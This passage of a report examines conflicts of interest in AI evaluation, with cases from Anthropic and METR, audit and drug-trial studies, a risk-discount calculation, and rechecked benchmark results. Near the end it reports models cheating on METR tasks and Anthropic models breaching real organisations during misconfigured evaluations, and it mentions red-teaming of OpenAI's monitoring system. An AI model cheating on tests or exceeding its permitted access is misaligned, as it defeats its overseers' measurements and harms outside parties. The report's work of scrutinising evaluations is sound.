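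These replies are compatible with much of the Reuters account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and a company can shape a report through redactions without approving every sentence. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If an evaluator worked under such a clause and did not mention it, its readers have received a late disclosure of a restriction that applied all along. It may be enough to ask the evaluator whether the developer ever used the clause and what it removed.

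On October 15 Anthropic published its terms for METR and a plan for three levels of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* summarises.

| Level | What the evaluator receives | What it may publish | Evaluator at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions it can publicly dispute | None named |
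| Third | Access much like an employee's | Much the same as the second level | METR |

At the third level, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture details. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

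METR's embedded team also works separately from the rest of the organisation. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer METR colleagues can catch a mistake.

The new terms came after METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic and are mostly a favourable change. They give no reason to reopen those reviews, though METR may have a reason to revisit them voluntarily if its staff can now see internal records that they previously had to take on trust.

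SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but SecureBio's own rules don't let developers remove unfavourable findings. These terms are compatible if Anthropic uses its approval only to protect confidential details. Anyone relying on the review should ask SecureBio whether Anthropic withheld approval for any other reason.

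### What redaction did to one report

METR published a large assessment of Anthropic on November 5, two weeks before the company's listing. It had studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It also concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration.

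METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with this fact and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The redactions are more serious because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might have read it differently cannot examine it.

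Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The argument has some force, but it would also justify hiding almost any evidence about the causes of rapid progress, and outsiders cannot judge how much Anthropic withheld because of it.

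This project did not test the October terms. McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded evaluation, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the narrow categories it later accepted for the embedded team. But the report shows that disclosing a restriction does not remove it. Readers knew on the first day that they could not see most of the best evidence, so there can be no late disclosure of that fact. However, anyone who needs to reopen the estimate in a year will need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence behind it.

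### The next invitation

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see unreleased models has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even without a threat. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

The clearest evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research's investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about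 deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

The admission is unusually useful because it helps a reviewer identify which parts of the report to recheck. METR's hope of being invited back may have changed the emphasis and tone, but is unlikely to have changed the transcripts or the counts of agents. Someone reopening the report could compare the first draft with the published version without running new tests.

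Gyges goes further and argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic at all, since Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic does have that legal power, but METR's conduct since then counts against the strongest version of the claim. In November, METR found that Anthropic had publicly understated its acceleration. This was awkward for a company about to sell shares, though some investors may have welcomed the news that progress had doubled. OpenAI also did not shut METR out after the Hugging Face report. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

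Dependence on access is still the hardest of these ties to put a date on. Purchases and shareholdings leave contracts or other records, but a tester may soften a sentence for fear of losing access without telling anyone. If a developer cuts off an evaluator after a critical report, the cutoff cannot have altered that report, but it does give reviewers a reason to look again at milder reports by evaluators that the developer kept.

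## How much should a result be discounted once a conflict is known?

Once a reviewer knows that a tester has a tie to a developer and when it began, they must decide how much to discount the result. Researchers have measured the effect of such ties in pollution control, credit rating and medicine. Their findings range from ratings that rose by a fraction of a grade to auditors who passed most of the violations they saw. These figures don't transfer to AI, but the studies show which parts of a result a conflict tends to distort. The reviewer can then use a short calculation to turn a suspicion into a level of risk.

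### When the client hires the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the clearest measurement. It reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court scheme had required heavily polluting plants to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Among plants that disclosed the price of their audit, the average was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

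The researchers randomly chose about half of the experiment's 473 plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of these auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated measurements at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

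Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading looks legal but not suspiciously low. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that band.

Across all pollutants, about 44% of the colleges' readings were over the limit, compared with about 16% of the auditors'. If the auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, they passed about 65% of the readings that should have failed, compared with about 14% under the new arrangement. For the regulator, a pass from an auditor hired by the plant lowered the chance of a violation only from 44% to 34%, while a pass under the new arrangement lowered it from about 39% to 8%.

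Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading when the pool paid. The payment arrangement seems to have mattered more than the auditor's character, so an AI evaluator's honest record under one contract is only limited evidence about its work under another.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from ending payment by the client. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, though the researchers had not randomised that step. A pooled fund for AI evaluations might achieve much less without bonuses and repeat measurements.

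A change in who paid coincided with a much smaller shift in bond ratings in the 1970s. Standard & Poor's (S&P), which rates how likely borrowers are to repay, charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched and no different afterwards. They rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, which cut an issuer's borrowing cost by about a tenth of a percentage point.

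There is a lot of variation around that average. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) report that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. A uniform discount on all of S&P's ratings would have been too large for the sound bonds and too small for the weak ones.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), however, reinterprets the same rise as a sign that ratings became more informative, because agencies paid by issuers got better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can re-measure a bond the way the colleges re-measured a chimney. The closest check on a rating is whether the bond defaults, and a default may come years later or never. AI evaluators have much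 the same problem when they test for a rare harm.

Having someone else pay for a test can also create a new conflict. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) offers preliminary evidence that the paying investor's own position can bias a rating, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. If a competitor or a customer who wants to get out of a contract pays to re-test an AI system, that result should be discounted too.

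### When the tester hopes for a job

One person's conflict of interest may distort a narrower set of results. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work at firms they had rated. Using other agencies' ratings as a benchmark, they found that these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before moving, but found no evidence that they did so for other firms.

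Similarly, Lourie (2019) found in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* that equity analysts, who advise investors on shares, issued biased earnings forecasts, target prices and recommendations in the year before joining a company they covered.

If an AI tester leaves to join a developer, the first results to review are the tester's judgements about that developer from the year or so before the move. Financial regulation requires a similar review at rating agencies. The evidence gives much less reason to doubt the tester's conclusions about other companies.

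The hope of a job can even make a tester more careful. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at Moody's and 24,406 ratings of securitised products, which are investments backed by pools of loans or similar assets, between 2000 and 2009. Kempf used later corrections to the ratings, made by a separate team at Moody's, to measure each analyst's accuracy. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank that arranged such deals. Kempf estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of such a job improved an analyst's accuracy by 38% to 44%.

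However, optimism about one bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of a job at that bank. Kempf therefore suggests that barring analysts from joining firms they had recently rated would harm accuracy less than barring them from joining the industry at all. A broad ban would probably lose even more expertise in AI, where so few people know how to test a frontier model.

### What sponsorship does to drug trials

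Medicine has the largest body of evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 1.17 to 1.37. They were 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, though the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality. Only four papers compared findings about harms, and their combined result was too uncertain to show a difference.

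A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent trials favoured the product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would. It does not mean that sponsored trials exaggerate a drug's benefit by 27%. If the sponsored products were no better than the others, about a fifth of the favourable sponsored results would be due to sponsorship (1 − 1/1.27 is 21%). The true share may be lower, because companies may prefer to pay for trials they expect to succeed.

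The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard signs of sound method and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. When an AI evaluation comes into doubt, a tidy account of its method should therefore offer little reassurance, and comparing its summary with its tables is an easy first step.

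Publishing the method may not help much either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, in a sample of highly cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The share was 90% when the full protocol (the plan for the trial) was available and 84% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages may be unusually high if favourable results attract more citations.

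### Why the figures do not carry over to AI

AI evaluators work under different pressures. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and firms in that market won business by offering lenient reports at low prices. AI developers choose among far fewer evaluators, some of whom take no fee. Evaluators depend on developers for access and permission to publish, and none of these studies measured how that kind of dependence affects results. The direction of the bias also varies more in AI. A drug company nearly always wants a trial to show that its drug works, whereas an AI developer may want a high score on one test and a low score on another.

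Researchers also need to know who paid for a study. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that analysts can sort so many clinical trials by funder because most trial reports declare their funding. AI contracts are often private, and public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

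A harder problem is that there is no known true answer to check an AI test against. The colleges could go back to the same chimney, but re-testing an AI model gives only a second imperfect estimate. Researchers could solve this by training a hidden ability into some copies of a model and not others. They could then randomly assign testers to one of two contracts, only one of which gave the developer control over payment and publication, and count how often each group missed the ability. The results would give a discount for AI testers, at least under those two contracts.

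### Turning doubt into a number

Without a measured discount, a reader can still work out what a given amount of doubt implies. In this invented example, a customer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous. An honest tester passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, the tester passes 855 of the 900 safe ones and 20 of the 100 dangerous ones. Only 20 of the 875 systems that pass are dangerous, so a pass lowers the risk from 10% to 2.3%.

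The customer then learns of a conflict and thinks there is a 50% chance that it compromised the tester. A compromised tester passes all safe systems and 90% of dangerous ones. Averaged over the two possibilities, 877.5 of the 900 safe systems and 55 of the 100 dangerous ones pass. The chance that a passing system is dangerous is now 55 out of 932.5, or 5.9%.

The general formula is

risk after a pass = p · D / (p · D + (1 − p) · S)

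where p is the risk before the test, D is the chance that a dangerous system passes and S is the chance that a safe one does. If c is the chance that the tester was compromised, then in this example

D = 0.20 · (1 − c) + 0.90 · c

S = 0.95 · (1 − c) + 1.00 · c

A pass leaves a risk of 2.3% if the tester was independent and 9.1% if the tester was compromised. When the two are equally likely before the test, the risk after a pass is slightly higher than the midpoint of 5.7%. This is because compromised testers give more passes, so a pass raises the chance that this tester was compromised from 50% to 53%.

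If a tester passed every safe system and 65% of dangerous ones, the rate at which the Gujarat plants' own auditors passed excess readings, a pass would leave a 6.7% risk that the system is dangerous. The customer would learn only a little from such a pass.

### When a hidden tie is a warning in itself

At worst, a bad tester makes the test worthless. If the tester passed every system regardless of its safety, the pass carried no information, and the estimated risk returns to 10%, its level before the test. It goes no higher, because learning that a test was bad is not by itself evidence that the system is dangerous.

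The exception is when the concealment is evidence of danger. Suppose developers of dangerous systems are twice as likely to hide a tie to their tester as developers of safe ones. Discovering a hidden tie then doubles the odds of danger from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the risk from 10% to about 18%. If the test was worthless, a pass leaves the risk at about 18%. Even if there is only a 50% chance that the tie compromised the tester, the risk after a pass is about 11%, still above the 10% risk before testing.

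Whether to make this adjustment depends on who hid the tie and what they knew. If a tester hid some shares from the developer as well as the public, the secrecy is hardly evidence about the model. But if the developer's staff had found a serious problem and the developer then secretly paid the tester, the payment is strong evidence that the problem was real.

### What a second test is worth

A higher risk matters only if it changes what someone should do. Suppose the customer would lose 100 by leaving a dangerous system in use and 4 by restricting any system, safe or dangerous. The customer should then restrict the system if the risk that it is dangerous is above 4%. Before the news, the risk was 2.3%, so the customer would keep using the system and lose 2.3 on average. After the news, the risk is 5.9%, so continued use would lose 5.9 on average, and restricting the system is better.

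The customer could also pay for a new test by an honest tester. Before the news, the system would have a 6.7% chance of failing that test. The customer would then restrict it, which adds 0.27 to the expected loss. The 0.46% chance that the system is dangerous and passes again adds another 0.46. The expected loss would therefore fall from 2.29 to 0.73, so the test would be worth about 1.6.

After the news, the same calculation gives an expected loss of 1.56 with the test and 4 without it, so the test is worth about 2.4. At a price of 2, it would not have been worth buying before the news, but it is now.

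| Chance that the tester was compromised | Risk after a pass | Best choice without a new test | Value of a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | Keep using | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.0% | Keep using | 2.1 |
| 25% | 4.1% | Restrict | 2.8 |
| 50% | 5.9% | Restrict | 2.4 |
| 75% | 7.5% | Restrict | 2.1 |
| 100% | 9.1% | Restrict | 1.7 |

The test is most valuable when the risk is close to 4%, because the customer is then least sure what to do. At a price of 2, the test is worth buying if the chance that the tester was compromised is between about 7% and 79%. Below that range the customer can rely on the first pass, and above it the customer should restrict the system.

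That upper limit exists only because restricting the system loses little in this example. A hospital that had built its work around the system might lose 20 by restricting it. For that hospital, the value of a new test keeps rising as doubt about the tester grows, from 0.5 with a trusted tester to 2.8 at a 50% chance of compromise and 4.9 when compromise is certain.

The effect of a hidden payment also depends on the starting risk. If that risk were 1% instead of 10%, news of the payment would raise the risk after a pass from 0.2% to only 0.6%. The original customer would keep using the system, because 0.6% is below its 4% threshold, and should pay no more than about 0.2 for a new test. The same hidden payment can therefore be material for a model that might help with bioweapons but immaterial for one that sorts email.

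All these values assume that the two tests err independently, so a dangerous system that passed the first has only a 20% chance of passing the second. In practice, two honest testers may use similar tasks and miss the same things. In the extreme case, the new test would repeat every mistake an honest first tester would have made. It would have been worth nothing before the news, because the system would be certain to pass again. If a compromised tester passes everything an honest one would and more, the new test would be worth about 1.6 after the news. It could still correct a dishonest pass, but it would no longer be worth a price of 2. A customer who pays for a second test should therefore want different tasks and a different approach to elicitation.

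### Counting the same conflict twice

The calculation applies only to what a reader has newly learned. If the customer knew from the start that the developer was paying the tester, and assumed a 50% chance of compromise when the result came out, it would already have estimated the risk at 5.9%. A newspaper story about the same payment a year later would be no reason to change that estimate. If the customer reacted to the story by raising its doubt to 75%, its estimate would rise to 7.5% without any new evidence.

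People sometimes discount a result in advance. Before the experiment in Gujarat, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator's reviews were mostly a formality. A scandal about who paid the auditors would therefore have changed few minds. But a regulator who ignores all the audits also loses the information in the honest ones. After the experiment's new auditing arrangement made the audits more reliable, the plants it covered cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

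It is harder to tell whether bond investors made a similar allowance in 1974. If they had fully discounted S&P's higher ratings, the issuers should have saved no interest, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that the issuers did save some. Investors may have trusted the ratings too much, or the ratings may have become more informative and deserved that trust.

A vague disclosure makes it hard to know what readers have already taken into account. If a report mentions only "support from the developer", one reader may assume that the tester got free use of a model, and another that the developer provided most of the tester's income. When the contract becomes public, each should adjust only for the difference between what it contains and what they had assumed, which may raise or lower their confidence in the result. A customer who had assumed a 50% chance of compromise might lower that estimate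 to 10% after reading that the developer had no control over the findings. The risk would fall from 5.9% to 3.0%, and the customer could lift its restriction without paying for a new test.

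## What happened when published AI results were checked again?

Nobody has measured how much conflicts of interest distort AI evaluations the way Duflo and colleagues did for pollution audits. The nearest evidence comes from a handful of published AI results that someone later rechecked. In the two best-known cases, the developer had an advantage that readers learned about only later, and the released model scored far below the announced figure. Other results changed because of faulty tests or calculation errors, which can happen without any motive to mislead.

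### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, "in aggressive test-time compute settings". These settings let the model use a great deal of computing on each answer. No other available model solved more than 2%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

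The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI and introduced it only a month before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the institute needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor, and received it only ahead of that announcement. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the solutions. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that nobody had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. Epoch accepted the criticism and conceded that its contract would have allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

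Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would see only the questions in that set. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. The disclosure was late, because OpenAI already had the answers when it ran the test.

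The Decoder reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout set. The holdout set was a sensible precaution, but its 50 problems can only reveal a large effect. If o3's true success rate was 25% on every problem, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on those 50 problems and on the 250 that OpenAI had answers to. Comparing the two scores would probably expose a model that had memorised the solutions, but could miss one that had gained 5 or 10 points from them.

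Epoch published its own test of the released o3 on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model solved about 10% of the problems, 15 points below the earlier result. If both tests used around 300 problems, that difference is about five standard errors, far too large to explain by chance.

The difference between the two scores may have several other causes. The released model was probably a different version from the one OpenAI tested in December, which had more computing power behind it. OpenAI said it had "tuned" the released version "for speed" (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). The problems may have differed too, since Epoch was still adding to FrontierMath between the two tests. With several things changing at once, the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

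The lower score counts against the worst suspicion about OpenAI's access, that it trained o3 on the solutions. If it had, the released version would probably have memorized them too, and would hardly have needed extra computing to reproduce them. OpenAI may still have gained a subtler advantage. The LessWrong post repeated a second-hand claim that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which means checking a model's progress during development. A developer can use such checks to choose the version that happens to score best on a particular benchmark, without training on the answers.

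Epoch promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the outset. In June 2026 it issued a corrected version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The dispute over funding had not revealed these errors, although they could have affected every developer's score. By September Epoch considered the hardest tier saturated, meaning that the best models had solved nearly everything in it.

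### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, which began as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and is now simply Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into scores. On the usual scale, the chance that a model with score *a* beats one with score *b* is

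1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, according to a comment at thezvi that quotes the announcement. That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that other testers soon found the downloadable model performed differently, and that Meta acknowledged it had entered a special version.

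LMArena reviewed the result itself. It released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It also added the public version to the ranking. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". By April 12, less than a week after the first reports, the standard version of Maverick ranked 32nd.

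The cause is much clearer than in the o3 case, because LMArena tested both versions on the same platform. Style accounts for part of the experimental version's success, since that version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting. The drop to 32nd sounds worse than it was, because The Decoder points out that the score differences between models were often marginal.

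Meta had some defence because LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and the entry's name included "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. But nothing indicated that the score did not apply to the model readers could download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality elsewhere on early technical problems in running the model.

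Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). His account is weak evidence about who did what, because he had barely been involved with Meta's language models for years and was leaving to found a company with a different approach. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, which, if true, was a larger consequence of the re-test than any change on the leaderboard.

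### The dispute over private testing

A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one entry. They analysed records covering 2 million LMArena votes and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the release of Llama 4. Google had privately tested 10 between January and March, and the academic laboratories had tested none. A developer could look at all its private scores and publish only the best, the kind of selection described earlier for repeated test runs.

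How much this helps is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures for the gain in its simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that both figures depend on how widely the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the effect would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

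Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real leaderboard, secretly entering the same model under two names. It scored 1069 under one name and 1052 under the other, with four competing models in between. LMArena replied that the scores were consistent because their margins of error overlapped.

LMArena is right about that. The published margins are roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11 points if they are 95% intervals. Two identical entries would then differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this supports the researchers' argument, because a developer that picks the best of several scores is exploiting chance. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 21 points too high on average. That is only a fifth of the paper's larger figure, but about twice what LMArena estimated for almost twice as many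 entries. An extra 21 points would raise a model's chance of beating an equally good competitor only from 50% to 53%, but it could move the model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

The inflated score appears at launch, when the developer announces it and journalists report it. New votes gradually remove this advantage, as LMArena says, but a correction a month later reaches fewer people.

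*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending LMArena's position, makes the more important point that variants' scores differ partly through luck and partly because one variant is better. Choosing the better variant is harmless and part of what a benchmark is for. This is a good answer if the developer then releases the winning variant. Meta did not, so customers never received the better model that had earned the score.

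Both sides had something at stake. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies it criticised, and they began the study after coming to believe that LMArena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely. LMArena was defending its reputation in the month after it became a company. The estimate of 21 points does not depend on either side's simulation, because it uses only the margins of error around the published scores.

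### Arena's new rules and new customers

LMArena changed its leaderboard rules after both disputes. Under its September 2025 policy, the score of any model that a developer tested anonymously before release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The policy is broader than LMArena's first promise, which covered only developers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

By April 2026, Arena's policy also included an automatic trigger for re-evaluation. A developer can list a model up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. Developers may still test several variants in private without publishing the scores of those they discard, though Singh and colleagues had wanted those scores published. Readers therefore can't tell whether a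 new model's preliminary score is the best of two variants or 40.

Arena's independence has changed more than its rules have. It began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses in September 2025, and by June 2026 the service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. They pay for what they use, so a developer unhappy with its ranking could easily spend less.

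Arena's paid service began five months after the Llama 4 ranking, so these sales matter more for decisions that Arena makes now. On September 30, 2026, Arena changed how one of its leaderboards for AI agents scores "steerability", according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The old method measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so it gave no credit to models that made fewer mistakes. The new method does. Arena expected the change to favour the newest frontier models, many of which come from companies that could be its customers.

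The change seems justified. An evaluator with no customers might well have made it too, and Arena published its reasons. But a reader could check whether commercial interests influence the ranking by looking at such changes over several years and seeing whether Arena is equally quick to fix faults that favor its customers.

### Coding tests that rejected correct answers

Faults in a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The same week that Llama 4 lost its place on LMArena, the testing company Artificial Analysis raised its score for Scout, another Llama 4 model, from 36 to 43 after it stopped rejecting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Maverick gained only one point from the same correction, so the old scoring rule had distorted the comparison between the two models.

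A larger case involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real problems in open-source software. A model must change the code so that it passes automatic checks. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024 by having people review tasks from an older one, and developers then quoted scores on it when they launched models.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training.

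A leaked task inflates a score, while a faulty check lowers it unless the model has memorised the one answer the check accepts. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark rather than calculate corrected scores, so the old scores can't be compared with corrected ones.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it benefits when people blame a model's failure on the test. It also examined the tasks that models failed, so it was likely to find checks that were too strict and to miss checks so lax that they accepted bad code. In its favour, OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had created, and the finding about leaked tasks cast doubt on its own past scores as well as its competitors'.

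Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* supports the overall judgement and rates the benchmark "Flawed", though Epoch has had its own business ties to OpenAI through the FrontierMath contract.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, and in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* it promised a clearer signal of coding ability. In eight months, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and found faults in it. The audit used an automated system that read models' attempts and the records of their failures to flag suspicious tasks.

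Such faults tend to come to light late because they account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's tasks have checks that no correct answer can pass. When the best model scores 23.3%, those tasks make up only about 13% of its failures, and most of the rest are real mistakes. When the best model scores 80.3%, the faulty tasks make up about half of its failures, so anyone who reads through them will notice that something is wrong.

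OpenAI uses progress in autonomous programming as part of its Preparedness Framework, so errors in coding tests can affect safety decisions. If a check rejects correct work, a model may look less capable than it is. In an advertisement, this lowers the developer's score by a few points, but in a hazard assessment it could justify weaker safeguards.

### Corrected time horizons

In March 2026, METR also corrected its time horizon estimates after finding an error in its own statistical modelling. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR could apply it to existing data, so it reopened the results without re-testing the models. There is no sign that anyone gained from the error.

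A 20% cut would have reduced METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 2 hours 10 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks had raised the same estimate by 28%. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals five or six weeks of progress. That could matter to someone forecasting when AI will reach a particular level, but would rarely change a decision about whether to use a model.

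The uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol was much larger. METR's three estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, though they came from the same runs and differed only in how METR treated cheating. At the same rate of progress, going from the lowest estimate to the highest would take about a year and a half.

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt measures something different. Counting it as a failure shows how long a task the model can complete without cheating. Counting it as a success shows how often the model passes by any means, which may be what worries someone guarding a computer system. Discarding cheating attempts will make the estimate too high if the model cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, because the remaining attempts will be the ones it was more likely to complete.

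### Old runs read again

Reviewers can also find something new in old records without changing any score. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. It found the problem by reviewing past runs.

Google had a similar delay. In September 2026, it confirmed an incident in a test run in May by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The public learned of the incident months after the test, even though an outside company had run it.

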